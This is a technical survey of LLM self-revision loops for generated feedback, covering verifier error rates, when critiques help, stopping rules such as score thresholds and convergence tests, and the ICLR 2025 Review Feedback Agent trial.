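| When the system sends an answer back | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right first answers broken | Wrong first answers fixed |
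| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single check rejects it | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks rejects it | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine checks reject it | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine checks reject it | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

About half of the first answers were right, so the last two columns are roughly comparable. Every rule changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Making the rule stricter or looser reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other.

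The collapse could come from selection, even if the models' judgement did not get worse with each round. A right answer leaves the loop as soon as the model recognises it, so the right answers left in the fourth round are mostly ones it has failed to recognise. The same would happen in a feedback loop, where a comment that is still good after three rejections is probably one the verifier will keep rejecting, and each further revision could make it worse.

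The way the loop ended was a good indicator of whether revision had helped. When the model accepted its final answer, revision broke 2.5% of correct first answers and fixed 6.4% of incorrect ones. When the model reported a mistake but couldn't locate it, revision broke 51.3% and fixed 2.0%. When the loop ran out of rounds, revision broke 77.4% and fixed 5.4%. Samanta and colleagues therefore returned to the first answer in the last two cases, and with this change the loop fixed more answers than it broke in nearly every round.

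The researchers also replaced the model's own check with one that had access to the right answers. This check showed only that an answer was wrong, not where the mistake was, and accuracy rose by 20 to 40 percentage points. The models could correct many of their wrong answers once those were reliably identified. In these experiments each model checked its own answers, so the results don't show whether a different model would identify more of the right ones.

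### Correct critiques that don't help

A verifier can correctly reject a draft and still fail to help the generator improve it. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied these two problems separately, using edits to diagrams written in the drawing language TikZ, such as removing the teeth from a shark. In each of up to five rounds, the generator changed the code, and the verifier scored the result and wrote a critique.

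Eight people rated how well the edits followed the instructions, with very high agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.898). Reux and colleagues counted an edit as perfect only if it scored 5 out of 5. The table gives the results for verifiers that saw both the code and the picture, using the best acceptance threshold for each pair.

| Generator | Verifier | Perfect edits accepted | Accepted edits that were perfect |
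| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Qwen3-VL 30B | 90% | 28% |

Both models accepted too many edits, but Qwen approved its own so readily that its approval was little evidence of their quality. Gemini's scores followed the human ratings far more closely for Qwen's edits (rank correlation 0.765) than for its own (0.448). Gemini's own edits were mostly good, which makes the remaining faults harder to rank.

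Qwen got 20 to 24 of 100 edits perfect on the first attempt. With Gemini's critiques and the best-performing versions of the verifier, it got 33 to 36 perfect after revision. It got 28 to 30 perfect when every critique was replaced with the same sentence, which said that the edit had not been applied and asked for it again. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from having another try. Qwen's own critiques did about as well as the fixed sentence. Gemini is both a different model and a better one, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

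Gemini, as the generator, started with about 75 perfect edits and gained only a few from its own critiques. The fixed sentence made its results worse because it prompted Gemini to redo edits that were already right. The best result, 85, came from a checker that gave no critique and only compared each picture with ones that people had rated as perfect. A real system wouldn't have those pictures, but the result shows that a strong generator benefits more from a verifier that stops revision once an edit is right than from one that gives advice.

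Reux and colleagues then examined 138 revisions by hand. Incorrect critiques mostly described things that weren't in the picture or were based on a misunderstanding of the instruction. Correct ones often failed too. Some were vague, some named a fault without suggesting a fix, and some covered only part of the problem. Others were about the drawing in general instead of the edit the user had asked for.

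Most revisions left the quality unchanged, mainly because Qwen couldn't turn the critique into working code. It would reformat the code, add a comment, shift the whole picture or change nothing. The revisions that produced a perfect edit followed critiques that were precise, complete, tied to the instruction and clear about what to change. Rewriting a sentence is easier than moving a shape by editing code, so a feedback generator would probably ignore fewer critiques. It would still struggle with a critique like "make the explanation clearer", which is correct but doesn't specify what to change.

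Generator models also differ in how well they use critiques. *RefineBench* (2025) tests this by telling models which checklist items their answers failed, and *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* cites it as evidence that some models improve much more than others. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) cites earlier work by Olausson and colleagues in which the largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's code. A designer with one strong model and one cheap one might therefore have the strong model do both the checking and the rewriting, although it would be checking its own revisions from the second round on.

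### Loops with a reliable checker

If unreliable verification is the main problem, repeated revision should work much better with a verifier that is never wrong. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using puzzles that an ordinary program can check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring requires giving connected points different colours. Blocksworld requires planning how to stack blocks, and a disguised version replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones.

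GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each of 100 problems of each kind. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program gives the first error | Same prompt again, program checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
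| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 95.8% of correct solutions. It kept replacing right answers until it ran out of attempts, so its score fell from 16 to 2. Blocksworld was the only puzzle where GPT-4 did better by checking its own answers. There, it accepted fewer than 20% of wrong solutions and rejected fewer than 20% of correct ones.

A verifier with moderate error rates isn't good enough when most answers are wrong. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of incorrect solutions and rejected 20.7% of correct ones. If only 5 of 100 attempts were right, it would accept about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The same verifier would do well with a generator that was usually right.

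Asking the same question again kept most of the gain, so Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the critique hardly matters. This fits three of the puzzles, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score to 87, compared with 68 for asking again without a critique. The difference may arise because a plan with one bad move is often easy to fix, while a failed attempt at the Game of 24 gives few clues to the solution. Most bad feedback comments probably resemble the faulty plan, since a comment with one misquotation usually contains plenty worth keeping.

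A reliable checker also helped a model newer than GPT-4. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) contains 121 competition problems that require finding an object with certain properties, such as a matrix with zeros only on its diagonal. These objects are hard to find but easy for a program to check. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 60.54% when it received feedback only on the format of its answers, and 66.94% when the checking programs also reported what was wrong with the mathematics.

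The improvement is modest, about a sixth of the gap between 60.54% and 100%, even though the checker made no mistakes and gave detailed explanations. A perfect critique of a failed attempt doesn't give the model the idea it is missing. In the researchers' early tests, models couldn't write correct checking programs, so a loop without human help would not have had such a checker.

A program can reliably check some parts of feedback, such as whether a quotation appears in the student's work or whether a suggested correction makes code pass its tests, but not whether a comment is clear to a particular student. Revising feedback only when it fails one of these reliable checks would avoid most of the false rejections seen here, but would leave other faults uncorrected.

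### Proof writing, where an imperfect verifier was good enough

Like feedback, written mathematical proofs are ordinary prose, and no program can confirm that each step follows unless someone translates the proof into a formal language. Yet loops in which language models check and revise proofs have worked very well. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Huang and Yang showed in 2025 that such a loop could reach gold-medal level with models publicly available at the time. Aletheia, a 2026 system with separate generator, verifier and reviser roles, extended the approach from competition problems to research mathematics.

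*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains how its developers made a verifier more reliable. They trained a model to find faults in proofs, then added a second check, called meta-verification, of whether the reported faults were real. This greatly reduced invented faults, which can lead a generator to change something correct. They also rewarded the generator for finding and correcting problems before it submitted a proof. As the proofs got harder, they ran the verifier many times on each one and used the results to train it further without human labels.

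The way the system used the scores also protected it from individual mistakes. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a loop adapted from DeepSeekMath-V2:

1. The model writes a pool of proofs and checks each one several times. Each check gives 0 for a major error, 0.5 for a minor one and 1 for a correct proof, and the system averages the results.
2. It picks the highest-scoring proofs and revises them using the critiques from the checks that scored them lowest.
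3. The new versions join the pool without replacing the old ones.
4. The loop ends when a proof gets a perfect average or the system reaches its limit on rounds. It returns the proof with the highest score.

The average score is perfect only if every check rates the proof correct, so one lenient check can't end the loop. Old versions stay in the pool, so a bad revision does no harm unless it scores higher than the proof it came from. The essay and table loops lacked this protection because each new version replaced the last.

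This success didn't require a different model as the verifier, since the finished DeepSeekMath-V2 both writes and verifies proofs. Unlike the self-checking models in the other experiments, it was trained for the task and used a large amount of computation. Revision may not have been essential either. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* also mentions Nomos, which got top results on the 2025 Putnam competition by writing many solutions in parallel, scoring them and combining the results, without revising them in response to critiques.

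Repeated revision may be harder to apply to feedback than to proofs, because trained raters often disagree on whether a comment identifies the real problem, while mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof is correct. Dozens of checks per draft may also be too expensive for a comment on one homework answer. A designer can still train the verifier on human labels. Training on only 100 comments improved DeanLLM's agreement with people on content quality. The designer can also use a second model call to confirm each fault before the generator acts on it.

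Another option is to revise the rubric repeatedly. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a system that uses experts' comments on documents to refine a rubric over several rounds, so that a model using the rubric can better predict what the experts would say. In most of the tasks, scores rose both on the documents used for refining and on documents the system hadn't used. With generators from two other developers, the average score was 2.16 with an empty rubric and 3.69 with the best rubrics. A Gemini model did the scoring, so the gain still depends on that model's judgement. But the expert comments give each round a fixed human target, and the system can finish revising the rubric before any student submits work.

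## Stopping rules: score thresholds, iteration caps and convergence tests

More rounds of revision can make a good draft worse, and nobody reads each version while the loop is running, so the designer has to decide in advance when to stop. Most systems use one or more of the five rules below, where k is the round number, s is the verifier's score, x is the draft and d measures how much two drafts differ. The designer chooses N, T, m, δ and ε.

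| Rule | Stop when | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number of rounds | k = N | Good drafts get too many revisions and bad ones too few |
| Score threshold | s_k ≥ T | The verifier passes bad drafts, or nearly every draft falls on the same side of T |
| Several passes in a row | m checks of the same draft all pass | Some bad drafts pass every check, while good ones fail by chance |
| Small gain in score | s_k − s_(k−1) < δ | Random variation in the scores hides a real gain or imitates one |
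| Small change in the text | d(x_k, x_(k−1)) < ε | The text settles while it is still wrong |

A score threshold or a series of passing verdicts ends the loop by accepting a draft. Other rules, such as iteration caps and convergence tests, only stop the revision, so the system still has to select what to send.

### A fixed number of rounds

Cao and colleagues revise every comment once, and the system in the 2025 ICLR trial made at most two attempts. A fixed number of iterations makes the amount of computation predictable, but the best number varies between drafts and between criteria.

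*Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how extra rounds of revision affected written advice for rice farmers. Claude Sonnet 4 first wrote recommendations from a chart of what affected yields in 28 Japanese fields. In each of ten further rounds, it wrote code for more analyses, received the results and rewrote its advice. Twelve crop scientists scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7, in random order and without knowing which round each came from. The average score rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 after three rounds, then fell to 2.64 after ten.

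The criteria peaked at different rounds. By round 3 the advice had gained useful specifics, such as a water depth of 3 to 5 cm in cool periods. Conciseness fell from 4.8 at round 3 to 2.3 at round 10. Scores for considering costs kept rising until rounds 7 and 8, although the data contained nothing about costs, so the experts were rewarding economic advice with no evidence behind it. This was a single run on a single farm, and the generator received no critiques from a verifier, so three rounds may not be the best number elsewhere.

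### Setting a score threshold from labelled drafts

A score threshold can let easy cases finish sooner than hard ones, but the verifier's scores have to mean what the designer thinks they mean. Fourteen LLM judges scored farming advice 1.8 points higher on average than crop scientists did. With a threshold of 5, the version from round 10 would have passed on the judges' average of 5.18, although the scientists gave it 2.64. No version would have passed on the scientists' average scores.

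A threshold can also have little or no effect. DeanLLM's content scores were nearly perfect, so a threshold on them would have passed almost every draft. *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* set a limit in advance on disagreement within an ensemble, and none of its cases reached that limit.

To choose a good threshold, people label a sample of the generator's drafts as good or bad, and the verifier scores the same drafts. The invented numbers below describe 140 good drafts and 60 bad ones. At a threshold of 4, they give the same error rates as the earlier running example.

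| Score | Good drafts with this score | Bad drafts with this score | False acceptances if this is the threshold | False rejections if this is the threshold | Good share of accepted drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 60 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 70% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 51 (85%) | 2 (1%) | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 39 (65%) | 8 (6%) | 77% |
| 4 | 42 | 18 | 24 (40%) | 28 (20%) | 82% |
| 5 | 70 | 6 | 6 (10%) | 70 (50%) | 92% |

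The best threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs:

```
total cost = (cost of a false acceptance) × (false acceptances)
           + (cost of a false rejection) × (false rejections)
```

If both errors count equally, a threshold of 3 gives the lowest total, 39 + 8 = 47. If a false acceptance counts twice as much as the other error, the best threshold is 4, with a weighted total of 2 × 24 + 28 = 76. If it counts five times as much, the best threshold is 5, with a total of 5 × 6 + 70 = 100.

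Raising the acceptance threshold from 4 to 5 means rejecting drafts that score exactly 4. This prevents 18 false acceptances but adds 42 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than 42/18, or about 2.3, times as harmful as a false rejection.

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what the system does with rejected drafts. If it revises them, a false rejection adds another round and may make a good comment worse. If it sends nothing, the student misses a good comment. Catching a bad draft is also less useful if the generator can rarely repair it.

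Adding extra bad drafts to the sample improves the estimate of the false-acceptance rate, but the designer then has to rescale the counts to match how common bad drafts are in use. Suppose only 10% of drafts are bad, the error rates stay the same and a false acceptance carries a penalty of 5. A threshold of 5 then gives exactly the same total penalty as accepting everything, and a threshold of 3 or 4 gives a total about a quarter lower. Even with 60 bad drafts, the estimate is uncertain. If 24 of them pass, the 95% confidence interval for the false-acceptance rate runs from about 29% to 53%.

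*Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models* (Phung, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) sets a threshold this way for PyFiXV, which explained errors in students' Python programs. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, wrote each explanation. As in the hint system described earlier, an explanation was sent only if it helped a model repair the program in enough of ten attempts. To decide how many were enough, the researchers used an expert's ratings of feedback on 60 programs and chose the settings that sent the most feedback while keeping at least 70% of it good.

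On new programs from an educational website, the check raised precision, the share of sent feedback that was good, from 38.9% to 76.0%. It lowered coverage, the share of programs that received feedback, from 92.5% to 31.2%. A perfect verifier could have covered 47.1% of the programs at the same precision. On programs from a competition website, the check raised precision from 55.2% to 72.4% and lowered coverage from 98.8% to 64.2%.

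Phung and colleagues used the same procedure to set a limit on explanation length. Sending only the short explanations gave a precision of 48.6% on the educational website's programs. Perhaps no length limit reached 70% precision on the rated examples, or perhaps one did so by luck and then failed on new programs. A designer can detect the second problem by testing the chosen threshold on labelled drafts not used to choose it.

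For that test, *Theoria* (2026), which describes a verifier for written reasoning, recommends reporting coverage, precision and the difference in quality between accepted and declined outputs. If the two groups are about equally good, the verifier adds nothing.

### Several passes in a row

A designer who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances can require a draft to pass m separate checks. If the checks' errors are independent, a bad draft passes all of them with probability ρ0^m and a good one with probability (1 − ρ1)^m. At the running example's rates, three checks would reduce the false acceptance rate from 0.4 to 0.064, but only 51% of good drafts would pass.

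*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system that accepts a mathematical proof only after it passes verification five times and gives up on proofs that keep having serious errors. The system solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models. The same models had scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when they picked the best of 32 attempts. The system also revises its proofs and can double-check the faults the verifier reports, so the result doesn't show how much the five-pass rule contributed.

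The independence formula is too optimistic when the verifier repeats its mistakes. A bad draft that has passed four checks is probably one that the verifier tends to pass, so it will probably pass a fifth. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) calculated the effect for a case in which half of the answers are right, one check passes 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between two checks of the same wrong answer is 0.3. After five passes, 95.3% of the accepted answers are right, while the formula predicts 99.8%. After ten passes, only 98.2% are right.

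Those calculations assume that the verifier never rejects a right answer. If it sometimes does, extra checks can do harm. The table below continues the running example, in which 70% of first drafts are good, and uses invented assumptions about the verifier. In the last column, a fifth of the bad drafts pass every check and the rest pass each check with probability 0.25, so the average pass rate for bad drafts on a single check is still 0.4.

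| Passes required | Good drafts that pass | Good share of accepted drafts, independent errors | Good share of accepted drafts, a fifth of bad drafts always pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% | 86% |
| 3 | 51% | 95% | 85% |
| 5 | 33% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 | 11% | over 99.9% | 56% |

In the last column, two passes are best and five are worse than one. Each extra check removes a fifth of the remaining good drafts, but all the bad drafts in the verifier's blind spot survive. Han proves that this reversal can happen even when the verifier passes good answers more often than bad ones on average. It happens when a larger share of bad answers than of good ones almost always passes. Extra passes do less harm than in this table if most good drafts pass nearly every check.

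The rule therefore suits a lenient verifier better than a strict one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews results for both kinds on mathematics. One LLM verifier passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics, passed only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If AceMath's errors were independent, requiring three passes would reject more than three-quarters of the right answers.

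The system runs fewer checks on average if it stops at the first failure, and *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the expected number. In the running example with independent errors, a five-pass rule would need about 2.8 checks per draft instead of 5. Good drafts that fail a check still need another attempt.

Missing verdicts also cause a problem when several verifiers vote. With 14 verifiers, "accept if at least 10 pass the draft" and "reject if at least 5 fail it" are equivalent as long as every verifier returns a verdict. When some verdicts are missing, only the first rule counts them against the draft. Jain and colleagues got better results by counting rejections.

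### Weighing another round against its cost

A threshold chosen from labelled drafts separates good drafts from bad ones, but it doesn't take into account how much another round is likely to improve a particular draft. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat this as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between taking what they have and paying for a chance of something better. The goal is to maximise the expected value of the final output minus the cost of all the rounds. The best decision in each round follows from the Bellman equation:

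```
V_k(x) = max{ g(x),  −c + E[V_(k+1)(x′)] }
```

x is the current score, g(x) is the value of stopping now, c is the penalty for running a round, and x′ is the score after that round. E averages over the possible outcomes. V_k(x) is the value of deciding as well as possible from round k onwards. The system must stop at the cap, so V equals g there, and we can find the earlier values by working backwards one round at a time. The system should stop if the first term in the brackets is at least as large as the second.

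The best threshold could differ from round to round. Hammar and colleagues prove that a single threshold is optimal in every round before the cap under several conditions. Given the same random influences, a better current draft must never lead to a worse next draft, and the gain from a round must not grow as the score rises. The score must also never fall, which they ensure by always keeping the best version. Finally, they assume that value is proportional to the score and that every round costs the same.

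Under these conditions, a draft that has reached the threshold stays above it, so the number of remaining rounds no longer matters. The threshold is the score at which the expected gain from one more round equals its cost. In an invented example, a round costs 0.02 and raises a score of 0.5 by 0.15 on average, a score of 0.7 by 0.05 and a score of 0.8 by 0.02. The system should stop at 0.8. (VRR-Stop's break-even point concerns a different comparison, between repairs and damage, and leaves out the cost of a round.)

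Hammar and colleagues measured how scores changed as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1 each worked on 50 coding tasks for ten rounds. A program that failed its tests scored 0, and one that passed scored higher the less time and memory it used. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while each round added between a quarter of a cent and one cent to the cost. The fitted models of how scores changed satisfied the conditions for a single threshold.

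They then calculated the best thresholds and tested them on 50 other tasks against fixed limits of one to six rounds and an existing adaptive rule. The calculated thresholds gave the highest value after costs for all three models, at each of four settings for how much quality mattered. The best fixed number of rounds changed with the setting, so a designer using a fixed number would have to choose it again whenever prices or priorities changed.

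This success depended on running real tests to measure the score and on always keeping the best version. A feedback loop with a model as verifier guarantees neither. It can keep the highest-scoring draft, but that draft may not be the best. As with best-of-N, the highest score so far can rise through noise alone.

The calculation also treats all drafts with the same score alike, no matter how many times they have been revised. A comment that still scores 3 for accuracy after two revisions probably has a fault that is harder to fix than one in a first draft with the same score. If so, the expected gain from another round would be smaller, and the system should stop sooner. A designer could still use the method for feedback, but would need people to rate drafts from every round to estimate the gains.

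### Small gains in score

A simpler alternative is to stop when the score stops rising. This requires no estimate of future gains, and the verifier only has to rank the drafts correctly. In the farming study, the LLM judges' average was far too high but peaked at round 4, one round after the scientists' average. Yamaguchi and colleagues propose stopping once the highest score so far stops improving, then having experts check only the selected version.

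One study warns against relying on a single judge. Gemini 3.0 Pro's scores peaked within one revision round of the experts' scores on seven of eight measures, while scores from Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one. The study recommends testing judges against expert ratings first and excluding any from the same model family as the generator. With 14 judges and only one set of drafts, the best judge may have matched the experts by chance, so a second set of expert ratings would be a useful check.

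Comparing only consecutive scores is riskier. In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, scores fell even when the text hadn't changed, so stopping at the first round without a gain would sometimes end the loop because of noise. Waiting for two such rounds helps, but it adds another revision that could make the text worse.

### Small changes in the text

*AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses both the score and the text to decide when to stop revising. Its system uses Qwen-2.5-72B both to review and to rewrite abstracts of proposals for observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope. It stops after three rounds, or earlier if the cosine similarity between consecutive drafts is above 0.90 and their scores differ by less than one point. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of two texts, and identical texts get a 1.

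Wang and colleagues argue that the loop should stop only when both the text and the scores have stabilized. The generator sometimes makes only superficial edits, so the text may stabilize before the critique has been addressed. Scores can also stay the same by chance while the text is still changing. Requiring both tests makes an accidental stop less likely.

The one-point tolerance seems too wide. The largest change in the average score during the experiment, a drop of 0.99 points after the first revision, was still just under the limit. The standard deviation of the first drafts' scores was only 0.59. For a typical proposal, the stopping point probably depended mostly on the text test and the cap.

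The quality of the final drafts is also uncertain. While the average score fell, the reviewer's acceptance rate rose from about 33% to 99%, and the second revision changed little. Wang and colleagues interpret this as substantial improvement, but nobody checked the revised proposals by hand. In a separate test, the full reviewing system rejected only 46.7% of abstracts that the researchers had deliberately worsened. A single reviewer, as used in the revision experiment, rejected 58.5%. Because the reviewer is this lenient, high acceptance and a stable text are weak evidence of quality.

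In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) tested whether stopping a loop once the meaning of its output stops changing much saves computation. One agent answered questions that required combining facts from several passages, and another criticised the answers. The loop ended when the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) stayed below 0.06 for two consecutive rounds. On 60 questions, it ran for an average of 3.9 rounds and used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds. A model judge's quality score was only 0.004 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

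Simpler rules did at least as well. Always stopping after three rounds saved 53% of the tokens with no loss of quality. Sending the first draft saved 86% and scored 0.030 higher than six rounds, the best result of any practical rule. Waiting for the critic's approval saved no tokens because every loop ran to the cap. A version that also stopped when the quality score didn't rise used 129% more tokens than six full rounds because it ran a judge in every round.

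Choosing the best-scoring round for each question would have raised quality by 0.115, but no practical stopping rule identified those rounds. That figure is probably too high, because the same noisy scores both selected the best round and measured its quality. The questions had short answers that often needed no revision, and every role used an 8-billion-parameter model. Feedback comments may gain more from a second draft.

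A similarity test can miss that an answer is getting too long. One of the questions asked whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, which needs a yes or no, but the answer grew from 16 words to 82, 110 and then 162. The last step added 52 words with a cosine distance of only 0.007, so the loop stopped on the grounds that the meaning had settled. A feedback comment could become much too long for a student in the same way.

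Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, measured changes in the wording instead. GPT-5.5 revised each of 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times, with no critiques. The researchers counted a text as settled if two revisions in a row each changed its word count by less than 3% and had an edit distance (character edits divided by the length of the longer version) below 0.02. All 50 abstracts settled, after an average of 2.4 revisions at the model's default settings. The average edit distance after t revisions closely followed this curve:

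```
Δ_t ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070
```

The first term shrinks by about 60% each round. The second is a minimum level of small edits that continues indefinitely. With its randomness turned off, the model eventually returned every abstract unchanged.

A Gemini model compared three versions of ten abstracts and preferred the tenth revision every time, but no human raters took part. The abstracts had already passed peer review, and the prompt told GPT-5.5 to leave good sentences alone, so the result may not apply to a first draft of feedback. A verifier that makes a new request in each round could also keep the text changing.

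A draft that has stopped changing isn't necessarily good, because the generator may simply have no more changes to make. If the generator treats a false statement about ordinal variables as true and the verifier doesn't flag it, the statement will survive every revision. A convergence test can also miss a small but important edit. Adding "not" and a space to a 400-character comment changes it by about 1%, so Wu and colleagues' test would ignore the edit even if it reversed the advice. A convergence test is therefore a reasonable way to save money on revision, but a settled draft should still have to pass the accuracy check before anyone receives it.

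### What to do at the cap

If the loop runs out of rounds, or the text stops changing without passing, sending the last draft is the simplest option but hard to justify. In the farming study, the last version scored one point lower than the first. Samanta and colleagues got better results by going back to the first answer when a loop ran out of rounds.

Sending the highest-scoring draft protects against a bad final revision if the verifier can rank drafts. That isn't certain, since none of the models Kim tested on tables picked versions significantly better than chance. When the scores are close, the earlier draft is a sensible choice because fewer revisions could have damaged it. Even the highest-scoring draft has still failed the threshold and shouldn't count as a pass.

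Sending no feedback avoids false comments but leaves some students without help. PyFiXV sent none for more than two-thirds of the programs from the educational website. This may be acceptable if students can ask a teacher or get a compiler message, but it is a poor choice if they have no other source of feedback.

Human review costs the most per case, although few cases may need it. Bulut and Walsh's system referred only 1.0% of records to human reviewers. The cases that reach the cap are often those that most need human review. In the earlier example of hard cases, about 7 of the 100 students still have no accepted comment after three tries. For more than nine in ten of these students, every draft is bad, so neither another try nor a better choice among the drafts can help.

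If the verifier is strict, the drafts that reach the cap may instead be good ones that it keeps rejecting. A designer can find out which problem is more common by having people label a sample of these drafts. If a comment is accurate but slightly unclear when the loop reaches the cap, the system can reasonably send the highest-scoring draft. If every draft has failed on accuracy, the system should pass the case to a person or, if nobody is available, send nothing.

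## Field evidence: the ICLR 2025 trial and other systems in use

The Review Feedback Agent commented on peer reviews at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, so that reviewers could improve them before the papers' authors read them. It sent nothing if its feedback failed a set of final tests twice. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the system. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in 2026.

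### How the Review Feedback Agent worked

The system looked for three faults in a review: vague or unjustified criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It received the text of the paper and the review, but not the reviewer's scores. It then worked in five steps:

1. Two generators separately wrote lists of comments on the review. Using two produced a wider range of suggestions.
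2. An aggregator merged the lists and kept the better of any two similar comments.
3. A critic checked the comments against the paper and the review. Its instructions were to verify every quotation and factual claim, correct or delete false ones, fix anything confusing, and remove comments that were trivial or only praised the reviewer.
4. A formatter paired each remaining comment with the passage of the review it concerned.
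5. Four pass/fail tests checked that the feedback did more than praise the reviewer, spoke to the reviewer and not to the paper's authors, added something to what the reviewer had written, and had the right format.

If any test failed, the system regenerated the feedback once, with no information about what had gone wrong. The critic edited the draft directly instead of scoring it, so there was no score threshold before the final tests.

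Claude Sonnet 3.5 filled all five roles, from the two generators to the formatter. Thakkar and colleagues chose it after a blind comparison of its feedback with feedback from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The critic was therefore a new call to the same model that had written the comments, and it probably tended to miss the same problems.

None of the four tests checked whether the feedback was true. A specific, well-formatted comment that misread the paper could pass them all, so accuracy depended on the critic. The study doesn't measure how many false comments the critic removed or missed. Code could have done part of the critic's job by checking quotations against the paper, because the instructions required them to be word for word.

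The instructions also kept the risk of false comments low by favouring precision over coverage. They allowed a comment that the paper already answered a reviewer's question only if the generator was certain and could quote the passage, and such comments were rare. Nearly half of the feedback asked reviewers to make a concern about methods more specific, and writing such a request requires much less knowledge than correcting a mistake. The trial is therefore better evidence about feedback on vague comments than about feedback on mistakes.

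### How much feedback passed the tests

The trial covered 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews, chosen at random. Of these, 18,946 received feedback, 2,692 needed none according to the system, and 829 received none because their feedback failed the tests twice. Processing each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents, so the whole trial cost roughly $11,000.

Thakkar and colleagues report that over 96% of the feedback passed, but that figure seems to count reviews that needed no feedback as passes. Without those reviews, the rate is 95.8%. This rate allows up to two attempts, so more than 4.2% of first attempts may have failed. If every review had been equally hard, a failure rate of about 20% per attempt would mean that about 4% failed both times (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

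A high pass rate was likely because, before the conference, the developers had revised the prompts until the feedback on all 50 of their sample reviews passed. The pass rate therefore shows only that the generator could satisfy the tests.

### What changed when reviewers got feedback

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. The system posted its comments about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see them, and the reviewer could ignore them.

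Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. These groups aren't quite comparable, because the system gave no feedback on reviews it rated good enough. A fairer comparison uses everyone the trial selected for feedback, whether or not they received it.

| Outcome | Control | Selected for feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews updated | 9.4% | At least 22.4% |
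| Average words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of authors' replies to the review | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's answers | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The 22.4% is a minimum, calculated on the assumption that nobody without feedback made an update. In the trial, offering feedback more than doubled the share of reviewers who updated their reviews. The difference in acceptance rates between papers with no selected reviews and papers with at least one was not statistically significant.

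The causal estimate of the feedback's effect on review length is 14 words, the difference between the randomised groups, which include the many reviewers who changed nothing. Reviewers who updated after receiving feedback added an average of 80 words, but this figure isn't a causal estimate because they chose to update, and those who had submitted early were more likely to do so.

Thakkar and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to compare the reviews before and after the feedback, and estimate that reviewers acted on 12,222 of the 69,836 comments, or about 17.5%. The model's judgements matched human labels on 92% of a test sample. One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The feedback pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer pasted two suggested questions into the review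 word for word. A false statement in the feedback could reach the paper's authors in the same way, with the reviewer's authority behind it.

#### Blinded ratings

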